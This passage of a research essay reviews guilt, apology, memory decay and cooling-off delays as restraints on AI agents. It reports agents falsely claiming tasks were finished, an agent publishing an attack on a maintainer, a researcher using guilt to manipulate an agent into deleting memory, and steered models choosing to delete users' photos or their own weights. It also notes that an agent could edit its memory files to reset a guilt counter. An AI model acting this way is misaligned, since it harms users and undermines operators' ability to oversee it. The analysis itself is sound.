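| Careful, then cooperates | Same kind | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Careful, then cooperates | Careful, but keeps defecting | −10.1 | 7 |

The unconditional player loses points for its first offence and then cooperates nine times with a partner who betrays it each time. The defector earns 18 points, so other players copy it. The careful player loses only the points deducted for checking, and earns 7.9 against another careful player. An earlier version of the model gave the same result. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) summarises that cooperation does not emerge when players ignore their partners' guilt, but thrives when guilt is mutual.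 Something similar happened to GPT-5.2 in Payne's open-ended crises, where opponents learned that it would not retaliate.

Careful guilt isn't stable either. Once nearly everyone is careful, a player who stops checking saves 0.1 points per offence and so does slightly better. Unconditional guilt then spreads, defectors exploit it, and careful players displace the defectors.

The last row of the table matters most for language models. A partner who shows guilt and keeps defecting gets 7 points instead of 18, because it loses 1.1 points for each of its ten offences. Cimpeanu and colleagues find that cooperation peaks when guilt takes about as many points from a player as cooperating does, at least where everyone plays everyone. If the guilt penalty is much smaller, players accept it and keep defecting. If it is much larger, plain cooperators replace guilt-prone players, and defectors then exploit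 the cooperators.

Guilt does better when players have fixed neighbours. Guilt-prone players form protective clusters on a grid of 900 players with four neighbours each, and in networks of 1,000 players with a few well-connected hubs. Even unconditional guilt can survive in these settings. An agent that works with the same few colleagues is in a similar position, while one that answers email from anybody is closer to the population where defectors win.

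The players in this model are very simple and never make mistakes or talk. The model is about which restraints survive competition, and that matters if operators copy whatever setup gets results. An operator who is willing to lose some disputes can still keep a guilt-prone agent.

### Apologies and reputations among language models

A language model loses nothing by apologising. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) examined what models do after apologising. They told two copies of the same model how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had gone and asked each whether it wanted to apologise and why, in at most 30 words. They then showed each copy the other's answer and asked both for their next move.

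Mistral Large 3 apologised after being exploited, then continued to defect even when its opponent cooperated. This matches the last row of the table, where the cost of guilt is zero. Claude Opus 4.8 apologised even after both sides had cooperated. The other side learns very little from an apology that comes regardless of what happened. This also makes the apologies that Opus 4.8 agents left on Anthropic's server harder to interpret, although those agents did clean up their malicious code as well.

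In a second experiment, the models could add compensation to an apology. If a betrayal had left the betrayer with a penalty of 0 and the other side with 10, the betrayer could take on 5 of the 10 so that both had 5. Mutual cooperation followed when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apologised with compensation after a betrayal, but not when Claude and Mistral did.

So paying compensation seems to matter for some models. But each trial ended after the next move and the adjusted penalties had no further effect, so the compensation was only a nominal loss. The models were also apologising for betrayals that the experimenters had supplied, not ones they had committed themselves. The results are better evidence about what these models associate with an apology than about how they would behave after a real lapse.

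Appeasement also depends on who receives the apology. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), models played 20 rounds against a scripted partner with a good, bad or unknown reputation. After each round, they received a picture of the partner's face. The "cooperative" faces showed joy when both sides had cooperated and regret when the partner had exploited the model. The "competitive" faces showed the reverse.

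Older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, responded to reputation and facial expressions. They cooperated 58.5% of the time with partners of good reputation and 33.4% with those of bad reputation. Facial expressions made a smaller difference (54.6% against 43.6%), and we can't tell how much of it came from regret, because the partners who showed regret also showed joy. Newer models (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) relied mainly on reputation and on what the partner did, and expressions affected them only under some conditions. This is probably good, because agents have less reason to fake regret when showing it gains them little from other agents.

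De Melo and colleagues measured how models treat a partner with a bad reputation, not whether a model behaves better to protect its own. Their results do give an agent a reason to protect its reputation, since partners cooperate less with an agent that has a bad one. But that reason applies only if the agent will have another partner that can see its record. Some of the newer models consistently defected in the last round.

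### How a researcher exploited an agent's remorse

In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave OpenClaw agents email accounts, a chat server and memory files, and invited twenty researchers to try to break them. One agent, Ash, which ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, had posted an account of its first week that named six researchers without asking them. One of them, Alex, told Ash in the public channel that he was extremely upset. Ash apologised, said it should have asked for consent, and offered to remove his name.

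That is roughly what a considerate person would have done. But Alex was testing whether guilt could extract more, so he rejected every offer as inadequate. Over the conversation, Ash

- showed him the full document;
- deleted researchers' names, email addresses and research descriptions from its memory;
- showed him a record of those deletions, though not the whole memory file;
- offered to delete the entire file, then withdrew the offer as disproportionate, which Alex called another lie;
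- agreed to leave the server, and told people who had nothing to do with the dispute that it would no longer answer them.

Ash could not leave, because only an administrator could remove it, and Alex treated each minute that it stayed as a further injury. Ash announced "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times, but responded again whenever someone new addressed it. It did hold firm in refusing to delete its memory file, even when Alex offered forgiveness in return. The dispute ended when Ash's owner told it that the server belonged to Ash and that it should kick out anyone who wanted it gone, and Ash replied that it would stay.

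Shapira and colleagues conclude that the agent confused putting things right with obeying the person it had wronged. The guilt games suggest a more specific fault. In those games, an offence carries a fixed penalty, and the counter goes down once the player has served it. Ash had no fixed penalty to serve, because Alex alone decided whether it had done enough, and he had decided in advance that it hadn't. Limiting Ash's guilt to people it had really wronged would not have protected it, since Alex really was the injured party at the start.

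A better design would set limits on amends outside the agent. The harness could cap what an agent gives up for one offence, or require the owner's approval for anything irreversible. A privacy lapse might call for a correction, an apology and a note to the owner, however upset the other person says they are. This would sometimes be too little, so a person with a real grievance would need a way to reach the owner.

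The owner also undid more than an hour of promises with one message. Remorse that disappears on instruction does little to restrain an agent whose owner wants it to fight. Researchers provoked this single case on purpose, so it shows that the exploit can work but not how often. In another case from the same project, agents recognised an attempt at social engineering and resisted it.

### Changing the model's internal state

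A more direct approach is to change the model itself. At each step, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers. In a method called steering, researchers can look for a pattern in those numbers that goes with an emotion, then add that pattern while the model is running.

In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) built a steering method called E-STEER and tested it mainly on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. E-STEER describes emotion on three scales, each from −10 to 10: valence (unpleasant to pleasant), arousal (calm to excited) and dominance (powerless to in control). The researchers measured how often the model gave harmful, biased or invented answers under attack.

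| Setting | Change in unsafe answers compared with neutral |
|---|---|
| Valence −3 (slightly unpleasant) | 52.7% lower |
| Arousal −3 (slightly calm) | 21.7% lower |
| Dominance +6 (strongly in control) | 68.3% lower on average |

These effects are large, but the last one arose at least partly because, at high dominance, the model often gave a generic statement that it could not answer.

E-STEER has no scale for guilt or embarrassment. An embarrassed person feels bad and also feels a loss of control, which here would mean low valence and low dominance. Low valence made the model safer, but so did high dominance, which is the opposite of what embarrassment would involve. On these results, the safest setting would combine slightly low valence with very high dominance.

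Sun and colleagues also steered a small agent with separate parts for planning, deciding and acting. Its success rate rose by 28.0% at a dominance of +3, by 16.7% at an arousal of +3 and by 16.0% at a valence of −3. But success rate measures competence, and a more competent agent can also be better at carrying on a quarrel. To check that the emotional content mattered, they replaced the selected features with random ones on a logic test, which removed most of the effect. They used only a logic test for this check, so random features might have improved safety too.

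### When self-reproach makes things worse

Even if slight unpleasantness makes a model safer, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) give a reason in *The Pain Axis* not to add more. They used sentences about injury, grief, humiliation, moral failure and confusion to find a pattern for pain in 25 open models. When they added this pattern to a model working on neutral text, such as a sentence about putting a receipt in a drawer, the model wrote that it was worthless or a failure. It almost never mentioned a body, so what they call pain is close to self-reproach.

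They then offered steered models a choice of two buttons. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 32B, which they had first trained to stop denying that it has feelings.

| Choice | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete its own weights, or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |
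| Make its next answer worse, or do nothing | 0% | 4% | 11% | 14% | 21% |
| Send the user a false answer, or an accurate one | 0% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

(A model consists of numbers called weights, so deleting them destroys it.) The steering did not change the model's accuracy on factual questions, so it hadn't simply broken the model.

Adding a meaningless pattern of the same size also made the model choose harm more often (the "Random" column), so some of the effect comes from disruption of any kind. Tagliabue and colleagues ran 100 further random patterns. In four comparisons where the harmful button offered the model nothing in return, at most 5 of the 100 matched the effect of the pain pattern. On five buttons that promised the model relief, 22 of the 100 matched or exceeded it. When asked which button would be better to press and which would be worse, the steered model named the harmful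 one both times on 52% of prompts, so it seems to have been drawn to that button without preferring what the button did.

Ferrara (2026) repeated the button test in *All Quiet on the Neural Front* and found further limits. When the alternative was a harmless button that did nothing, the 32B model deleted the user's files more often under sadness (52.0%) than under pain (38.4%). The order of the buttons also had a large effect. Under pain, the model deleted the files in 67.3% of trials when the delete button came first and in 9.4% when it came second. When the alternative was the lamp, the model still chose the photos more often under pain (80.2%) than under sadness (29.2%).

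Ferrara mainly asked whether a model can report the state it is in. In 2,880 steered trials, the 32B model never named the pain, although a simple classifier could tell it from sadness almost perfectly by reading the model's internal numbers. An operator who used steering as a restraint therefore could not check whether the strength was right by asking the agent. The strength matters because, as Tagliabue and colleagues report, most choices stayed close to normal at half strength but depended on which button came first at one and a half times full strength.

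With too much steering, models got stuck writing long runs of self-accusation, then fell into repetition or nonsense. A chatbot that keeps calling itself a failure isn't attacking anyone, but it isn't repairing anything either, whereas people who feel guilty can do something about it and then stop.

These findings don't mean that an ordinary apology is a warning sign. Tagliabue and colleagues also gave the model 140 conversations in which a user insulted, dismissed or gaslit it, without steering, and it never chose the harmful button in 560 tries. The danger they found comes from adding distress artificially, as a developer would to create a guilt signal this way. They also raise a welfare concern, since a state that resembles pain would matter morally if the model experienced it. A counter in the harness avoids both the danger and the welfare concern.

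### Whether anyone has to feel it

The essay *Guilt* imagines a lawyer, Mr Dewey, whose angel punishes him whenever he swindles a client. His clients can trust him without believing he is kind, as long as they know the punishment would outweigh anything he gained by swindling them. On this view, much of guilt's value lies in the assurance it gives other people, and that assurance doesn't depend on what the punishment feels like.

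A signal nobody feels can therefore restrain an agent, as long as something acts on it. Arkin's guilt value works because software disables the weapon when the number gets too high. If the harness only sent the model the message "your guilt is now 7", the model could carry on anyway, as some of Payne's players did despite their own warnings. I think where the number is kept matters much more for restraint than whether the agent feels anything. OpenClaw agents can edit their own memory and instruction files, so an agent could reset a guilt value that its operator stored there.

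An agent might also keep the number low by hiding its faults. Ash told Alex that "the record is gone" when it had removed the names from its files but still had the whole conversation in its context. Shapira and colleagues treat this as imprecision, and nothing suggests that Ash was trying to escape blame. They also found agents reporting that they had finished tasks when the state of the system showed they hadn't. A penalty for harm that is discovered would give an agent a reason to make such reports more often. The harness should count offences from logs that the agent can't change, and add less to the number for a fault that the agent reports itself.

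Neither measure reproduces Dana's hesitation before her first bad email. She hesitates because she imagines how her teammates will react, whereas a guilt counter only goes up after someone has been harmed. To stop a first offence, the harness would need to forecast people's reactions before the message goes out and have a rule for acting on the forecast. A forecast alone might not stop an agent like the matplotlib one, which went looking for an audience.

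Appeasement depends more on what other people believe. A blush is convincing partly because hardly anyone can blush on purpose, while a model can write a moving apology without giving anything up. But people don't judge apologies by feeling alone. Ufeoshi and colleagues cite an experiment by Ohtsubo and Watanabe in which people saw apologies as more sincere when they involved a greater sacrifice. An agent that can't blush can still offer a repair that the other side can check. The matplotlib agent apologised to Shambaugh but left its attack online. Taking the post down would have required no feelings, and he could have confirmed it by reloading the page.

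## Forgetting: memory decay as a form of forgiveness

If the matplotlib agent had taken its post down, Shambaugh would still have remembered it. But people tend to hold old offences against one another less over time, partly because they forget the details. An agent's stored records fade only if a developer programs them to.

### Forgetting, forgiving, deleting and running out of room

Suppose Dana sent Tom a rude email three months ago. If Tom has forgotten the email, he can't bring it up, but he may be as angry as ever if someone forwards it to him. If he has forgiven her, he could recite the email and still not hold it against her. The company could also delete the email from its server, which would destroy the record for everyone but leave Tom's memory intact.

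Agents can also lose text when a session grows too long for their context. The harness then drops or shortens some of the text, usually starting with the oldest, however serious it is, so Dana's apology can go as easily as her insult. The lost text may still be in a memory store, where the agent can read it again the next day. Ash was in the opposite position, with edited files and an intact context.

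Memory decay is closest to forgetting. Whether it does the work of forgiving depends on the rule.

### How an agent's memory fades

A widely copied rule comes from Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, who filled a simulated town with agents run by an early ChatGPT model. Software logged everything each agent saw or did. When an agent had to decide what to do, the software scored every record in its log and put the highest-scoring ones into the model's context:

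score = recency + importance + relevance

The software scales each part to between 0 and 1. Importance is the model's rating of the event when it is recorded. Relevance measures how close the record's meaning is to the present situation. Before scaling, recency is 0.995^h, where h is the number of in-game hours since the agent last retrieved the record. This gives about 0.89 after a day, 0.43 after a week and 0.03 after 30 days.

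Because the clock restarts at each retrieval, a grievance that the agent keeps rereading never fades. If Dana emails every morning and her name brings up the March email each time, that email's weight drops to 0.89 overnight and then returns to 1. People also keep grudges alive by going over them, but here the software does it automatically whenever Dana writes.

Importance doesn't fade. Suppose the March email scores 0 for recency, 0.9 for importance and, because the agent is answering Dana, 0.9 for relevance. Its total is 1.8. A reminder from this morning to book a meeting room might score 1, 0.1 and 0.2, for a total of 1.3. The old insult ranks higher because Dana has just written, which is when remembering it could do the most harm.

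Park and colleagues also had their agents draw general conclusions from recent records two or three times a day and store these conclusions as new records. A conclusion such as "Dana is careless with figures" could therefore outlast every email that supported it. The original records stay too. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) describes the log as append-only, meaning that the software never removes records, and reports that most retrieval-based memories still use this scoring scheme.

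Hourly decay is also very slow compared with the speed at which an agent can act. The attack on Shambaugh took two hours, and a weight that falls by 0.5% an hour would only drop from 1 to 0.99 in that time.

### Newer rules, and what they are for

*FadeMem* (2026) gives each memory a strength that falls as

v(t) = v(0) · exp(−λ(t − τ)^β), with λ = λ_base · exp(−μI)

Here t − τ is the memory's age in days, I is its importance, and μ sets how much importance slows the fading. The exponent β is 0.8 for long-term memories and 1.2 for short-term ones, so long-term memories fade more gradually. Each retrieval strengthens the memory, but by less if the agent has already retrieved it often.

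*SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (2026) models the decay of a memory over time t as exp(−t/S), where the strength S rises with the number of times the agent has used the memory, its importance, the number of confirmations and its emotional salience. The software treats a memory as forgotten once the value falls to 0.05, which takes about 3S, so a memory with twice the strength lasts twice as long. Human memory works in a similar way, which is a drawback for forgiveness because people remember humiliations much longer than ordinary events.

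A designer can also change the shape of the curve. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) discusses a formula that Huang and colleagues proposed in 2025, based on the Weibull curve:

w = exp(−(t/η)^κ)

With η at seven days and κ at 1, the weight is 0.65 after three days and 0.14 after fourteen. With κ at 3, it is 0.92 after three days and below 0.001 after fourteen. The higher κ would let an agent keep a dispute in memory at nearly full weight while it is live and then drop it, rather like a limitation period in law. But t again runs from the last retrieval, so this works only if the agent doesn't retrieve the record in the meantime.

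ScrubJay-MEM, the system in *Caching for the Future* (2026), sets a decay rate for each memory according to its type and can revise that rate later. An operator could use this to make records of an offence fade quickly once the offender has apologised. This design comes closest to forgiveness of those discussed here, though somebody would still have to decide which apologies count.

Some memory systems forget less than their decay formulas suggest. In *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory*, Edogun, Obigwe and Mehmood (2026) measure time in turns of conversation. An ordinary fact starts with a weight of 1, which falls by about 5% a turn. After 46 turns without a retrieval, the weight reaches 0.1 and the software moves the fact from working memory to an archive. Ten retrievals slow the decay enough for a fact to stay in working memory for 206 turns. But the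 software searches the archive for every question, and it ignores the weights when it ranks results because using them made the right answers harder to find. It could therefore still retrieve a record of a past wrong after the record's weight had decayed.

The same system does lose wording, because it stores short facts in place of the conversation. A remark that a novel was gripping becomes a record that the speaker read it. When Edogun and colleagues compared this with searching the full transcript, short facts did better on questions about dates (71.7% correct against 46.1%) and worse on a set whose answers mostly depended on phrasing (35.9% against 50.4%). An insult stored this way might lose its sting, but an apology might also lose whatever made it convincing.

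None of these rules is designed for forgiveness. *FSFM* (2026) justifies forgetting by efficiency, memory quality and security, and the system in *Selective Forgetting* (2026) removes memories that are obsolete or of little use. These criteria favour keeping a grudge, because it is important, emotional and often retrieved. An operator who wants forgiveness should time the decay from the offence and not let later retrievals restart it.

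### Longer histories, less cooperation

The best evidence that forgetting helps agents get along comes from a cruder method, which is to cut the history off after a fixed number of rounds. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had copies of seven open models play four games:

- the prisoner's dilemma;
- a public goods game, in which three players choose whether to put a point into a pool that grows by half and is shared equally;
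- the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each claim between 2 and 5 points, both get the lower claim, and the lower claimant also gains 2 while the other loses 2;
- a trust game, in which one player can double its points by defecting on a partner who cooperates.

Each game lasted up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of another round after each one. Liu and colleagues told the models this in the prompt, asked them to maximise their long-run total, and showed them the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. They ran every combination three times.

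Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The other ten stayed above 90% at every length from two rounds up. These are some of the cooperation rates:

| Game and model | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B | 47.4% | 92.1% | 23.4% | 20.6% |
| Public goods, GPT-OSS-120B | 0.0% | 75.4% | 23.1% | 4.0% |
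| Public goods, Llama-3.3-70B | 2.9% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Traveler's dilemma, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 25.9% | 88.9% | 34.7% | 8.0% |
| Trust game, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.2% | 50.8% | 32.8% | 6.9% |
| Trust game, Mistral-7B | 14.5% | 37.8% | 39.3% | 34.8% |

Most of the 18 falls are very large, but a few are small, such as Mistral-7B's in the trust game. GPT-OSS-20B's result in the prisoner's dilemma is also unusual, because five of the other six models almost always cooperated in that game at every history length above zero. Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation collapsed in one game and was unaffected in the other three, so the effect of a long memory on a model can depend on the game.

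Having no memory was usually worse than having a long one. With no history, every model cooperated less than 15% of the time in the trust game, and six of the seven cooperated less than 12% of the time in the public goods game. An agent that can't remember cooperation can't reward it, so its partner gains nothing by cooperating. A developer who wiped an agent's memory after every exchange would remove its grudges, but also its partner's reason to cooperate.

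### Why the history does harm

Long prompts can make a model perform worse whatever they contain, so Liu and colleagues kept the trust game's history at 80 rounds but replaced all except the two most recent with invented rounds in which both sides had cooperated. Cooperation rose from 6.9% to 97.4% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 2.2% to 87.9% for Llama-4-Scout, so the length of the prompt was not the main cause of the low cooperation.

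The models received a false record of kindness rather than forgetting anything, so this result is not clear evidence for forgetting. When given only two real rounds, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 50.8% of the time and Llama-4-Scout 45.0%. Removing the bad history therefore brings each model's cooperation to about half, and the invented good history accounts for the rest of the gain. An operator who gave a working agent such a false history would be deceiving it about the people it deals with, some of whom might be exploiting it.

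The models' written reasoning suggests that long histories crowd out thoughts of cooperation more than they provoke anger. As the history grew from 2 to 80 rounds, GPT-OSS-20B's use of words such as "trust" and "mutual" fell from 35.6 to 15.3 per thousand. Its use of words such as "betray" and "risk" fell slightly, from 14.4 to 12.9.

Reasoning step by step often made the decline worse. With 80 rounds of history, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round of the trust game when it had to answer at once, but in only 6.9% when it had to reason first. That is the largest gap Liu and colleagues found, and reasoning sometimes helped. In the public goods game with the same history, Gemma-3-12B cooperated 53% of the time with reasoning and never without it. Still, telling an agent to reflect may not calm it, because it may reflect on its grievances.

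In another test, an agent with two rounds of history played the trust game against one with 80. The agent with the short memory cooperated more in all five models. With Llama-4-Scout, its cooperation rate was 32.3%, compared with 4.2% for the other agent. The same player always had the short memory, and the two players have different payoffs, so the role may explain some of the difference. Cooperating with a partner that nearly always defects earns less than defecting back, so one-sided forgetting, like one-sided guilt, can make an agent easy to exploit.

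In groups of three, the effect of longer memory depended on the model. Among GPT-OSS-20B agents in the public goods game, replacing one short-memory player with a long-memory one cut the group's cooperation from 47.4% to 28.2%. Among Llama-4-Scout agents, the same change raised cooperation slightly, from 82.6% to 88.7%, and cooperation collapsed only when all three had long memories.

Finally, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of long-term reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, the trained model's cooperation rate in that game rose from 50.3% to 99.9%. Cooperation also rose in the other three games, which it had not trained on, to between 95.9% and 100%. So an agent can keep a long memory and still cooperate. But 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, and the trained model played only against copies of itself. It may have learned to cooperate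 with anyone, which would be a bad trait in an agent that deals with strangers. Liu and colleagues present the training as a test of the cause, not as a remedy.

All seven are open models that newer systems have overtaken, and the players could not talk to each other. A single message such as "that was a mistake" might have ended many of these feuds. The experiment also used a sharp memory cut-off, so it doesn't show whether gradual decay would work as well.

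### People with short memories

In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found a similar peak in people. They had 368 university students play 150 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in groups of eight, with an anonymous partner drawn from the group each round. The screen showed what the two players had done in their last zero to four meetings. Players couldn't tell who their partner was, so they could rely only on the history shown on the screen.

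Cooperation fell to about 10% among students who saw no history. It was highest, at about 60%, among those who saw two meetings, and significantly lower among those who saw four. Most students cooperated if their partner usually had, but bad memories affected them more than good ones.

The equation that Ma and colleagues fitted separates what a long memory does to good and bad relationships. If n of a partner's last L moves were cooperative, the chance of cooperating is

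(n/L)^(0.097L) × (1 − 0.3^L)

As L, the number of past rounds shown, goes from 2 to 4, the chance of cooperation rises from 0.91 to 0.99 with a partner who always cooperated. With a partner who cooperated half the time, it falls from 0.80 to 0.76. Extending the equation to ten rounds lowers it to 0.51, but this is a guess, since nobody in the experiment saw more than four. A longer memory therefore makes a good relationship safer but a mixed one harder to repair. The experiment controlled what people were shown, so it is not direct evidence about ordinary forgetting.

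### Forgiving without forgetting

An agent could instead keep the record and follow a rule about when to let an offence go. The best-known strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat, cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move. It handles mistakes badly. Suppose Dana and Tom both use it, and Dana defects once by accident. Tom defects in the next round while Dana cooperates, then Dana defects in reply, and they take turns punishing each other until another accident stops them.

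In 1992 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund ran a simulated contest among 100 strategies in which such errors occur. Strategies close to constant defection did well at first, then one close to tit-for-tat took over. As the philosopher Patrick Grim recounts, the eventual winner was generous tit-for-tat, which nearly always returns cooperation but also forgives some defections. The most it can safely forgive is

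g = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}

T is the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, and S for cooperating with a defector. Each part of the formula blocks one way of abusing the strategy.

The first part concerns a player who defects once and then cooperates. That player gains T − R immediately, but loses R − S in the next round if the partner retaliates, which happens with probability 1 − g. Defecting gives no net gain on average as long as T − R ≤ (1 − g)(R − S), which rearranges to the first part. The second part concerns a player who always defects and so gets an average of gT + (1 − g)P a round. Keeping that average at or below R gives the second part.

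With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the first part is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 and the second is 2/4 = 1/2. The smaller value sets the limit, so Tom can forgive one defection in three. A constant defector would then earn 5/3 + 2/3 = 2.33 a round, less than the 3 it could get by cooperating. After an accident, two players using this rule make an average of two retaliations between them before both cooperate again, and fewer than 2% of accidents lead to ten or more.

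The safe rate of forgiveness depends heavily on the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma that Liu and colleagues used, with payoffs of 300, 200, 100 and 0, the safe rate is one half. In their trust game, the tempted player gains 10 by defecting once and loses at most 8 in the next round, so even strict tit-for-tat would not deter defection, and no rate of forgiveness is safe.

Tit-for-tat and its generous version respond only to the last move, so in a sense they have very short memories, but they work without anyone deleting the record of earlier moves. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) studied players who take turns and sometimes err. It found that Forgiver, a strategy with a slightly different kind of forgiveness, did well. Forgiver retaliates once and then offers cooperation again, even if the other side has defected a second time.

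Language models can be persuaded to forgive. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 tended to hold a defection against its partner, but it began to cooperate again after reading that other players sometimes make mistakes. Gemini agents may need less prompting to forgive. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) fits equations to how such agents bid for a shared resource and compete as producers. In these equations, the weight an agent gives to other players' payoffs drops to near zero after someone stops cooperating, but it depends only on the latest round, so it can recover as soon as that player cooperates again.

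The harness could make the one-in-three choice and leave forgiven offences out of the context, so the operator wouldn't have to rely on an instruction to forgive.

### Lessons and repeat offenders

Some forgetting is harmful. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (2024) models players who choose strategies based on remembered payoffs, and perfect memory led to more cooperation than limited memory. An agent that forgets how its last quarrel ended can't learn from it. However, an agent can remember the lesson and forget the grievance. "Check the date on a spreadsheet before sending it" is useful for years, even without Dana's name attached. An agent could also let its memory of other people's offences fade while keeping a full record of its own, so that it doesn't wrong the same person twice.

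Repeat offenders are a harder problem. In the United States, credit bureaus must remove a bankruptcy from a person's record after ten years. The economist David Musto found in 2004 that lenders then gave these people more credit, and that these borrowers later tended to have more trouble repaying it. Economists who studied a mass deletion of old defaults in Chile found that it hurt people who hadn't defaulted, because lenders could no longer tell them from similar people who had, and so became warier of them. An agent that forgets which colleagues copy in the manager might likewise become a little guarded with all of them.

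An agent whose memories decay can still cut off some repeat offenders. Suppose each offence starts with a weight of 1 and loses 0.5% of its remaining weight every hour, that retrieving the memory doesn't restart the decay, and that the agent stops dealing with anyone whose total exceeds 3. Someone who offends daily passes 3 at the fourth offence, but someone who offends once a week never gets above 1.76. Because the rule misses people who space out their offences, forgetting is a poor fit for any system that relies on reputation.

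An agent whose memory decayed more slowly would catch more of them and forgive less. Serious offences could also be exempt from decay, as major betrayals were in the memory Payne gave his models. That is reasonable for fraud, but an agent that rates its own grievances will probably rate many of them as serious.

### A full log for people and a fading one for the agent

Deleting records can also destroy evidence. Shambaugh could reconstruct the matplotlib agent's activity only because GitHub had kept a record of it. If the agent's memory had been the only record and had faded in a week, nobody could have checked what the agent did.

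The harness can avoid this by keeping two records. One is a complete log that the agent can neither read nor edit, kept for the operator and anyone investigating a complaint. The other is the agent's memory store, where old offences fade. Tom's agent would stop bringing up March, but Tom could still look up what happened if Dana complained to their manager.

Forgetting works only if the agent has no other way to reach the old material. Tom's agent can search his email, so it can find the March thread even after its memory store has dropped it. It may also have access to the web, as the matplotlib agent did. An operator would have to limit searches too, for instance to the thread the agent is answering, which would make the agent somewhat less useful. The full log also needs its own expiry date, because a permanent record of everyone's worst emails is a privacy risk.

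An agent that can't see the past is easier to lie to. Dana could write that Tom agreed in March to redo all the figures, and his agent would have no way to check whether that was true. The harness could let the agent check one narrow question against the full log, such as whether Tom had agreed to this, and return only the answer.

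## Delay for people: cooling-off laws and send-delay features

Tom's ten o'clock meeting kept him from answering Dana until noon, and at least four things could have happened in those two hours. His anger could have faded. New information could have arrived, such as an email from Dana with the right spreadsheet attached. Someone else could have stepped in, perhaps a colleague who saw the draft and told him to leave it. Or he could have come back to forty unread messages and decided the argument wasn't worth picking up again.

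Each of these can keep Tom from sending the angry reply, but they depend on different things. His anger can fade even if he is alone and learns nothing new. New information helps only if he reads it before he replies, and a colleague can step in only if she knows what he is about to do. Effort puts him off only if he has to do something to send the reply. If his email program sends the draft automatically at noon, he has to act to stop it, so laziness makes the reply more likely to go out. To find out which of these made the difference in an experiment or under a law, we have to look at which ones the setting ruled out.

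### Ten minutes in a laboratory

The clearest evidence about fading feelings comes from the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but responders usually reject very low offers, giving up a euro or two to stop the proposer from keeping the rest. Like Tom and Dana's emails, this is retaliation that harms both sides.

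Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, had 168 students in Maastricht play the game with €10. In one version, responders answered as soon as they saw the offer and then filled in a questionnaire. In the other, they filled in the questionnaire before answering, which delayed their answer by about ten minutes.

| Offer to the responder | Accepted at once | Accepted after about ten minutes |
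|---|---|---|
| €1 | 0% | 66% |
| €2 | 16% | 75% |

Responders learned nothing new about the offer during the wait and were not allowed to talk to anyone. They were already in the laboratory and had to answer either way, so effort can't explain the difference. The remaining explanation is that their feelings faded. The questionnaire may have helped by distracting them, so ten minutes spent looking at the offer might not have worked as well. The questionnaire's content didn't seem to matter, since questions about favourite colours, intelligence-test puzzles and questions about social justice all gave similar results.

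Each version had only 42 responders, and not all of them received low offers, so the percentages are rough. The effect is still very large for such a short wait.

Calmer responders are also easier to exploit. Without the wait, offering €5 would have earned a proposer the most on average. With the wait, the most profitable offer would have been €1. Proposers knew whether there would be a wait, and those who expected one offered somewhat less. Guilt or forgetting on only one side also makes that side easier to exploit.

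### Waiting first, or deciding first and undoing it later

*Cooling-Off in Negotiations* (Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz, 2008) tested a 24-hour wait in an online experiment with 1,250 people, most of them students. Proposers could offer to split ten euros equally or to give the responder two. Responders answered immediately, then learned that an email 24 hours later would let them change their answer. Some people played for cash and others for lottery tickets, each worth €1 on average, with six prizes of €500.

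After a day, rejections of the unequal offer fell from 43% to 39% among people playing for cash, and from 28% to 21% among those playing for tickets. The cash result could easily be chance, because nine people switched to accepting and six switched to rejecting. With tickets, eleven switched to accepting and three to rejecting. The ticket result is significant in a one-sided test, but a two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.06.

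The experiments don't show that waiting a day has less effect than waiting ten minutes, because they differ mainly in the immediate answers. Online, 57% of the cash players accepted two euros immediately, compared with 16% in Maastricht, so there were fewer hasty refusals to reverse. After the wait, 61% of the online cash players and 79% of the ticket players accepted the unequal offer, compared with 75% in Maastricht.

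The online players in Oechssler and colleagues' experiment had also answered before the delay and could then change their answer, whereas Grimm and Mengel's players waited before answering. Oechssler and colleagues point out that people may not like to contradict their first answer, which would make cooling off look less effective than it is. About 7% of the responders who received the unequal offer never returned to the decision page, so their first answer stood.

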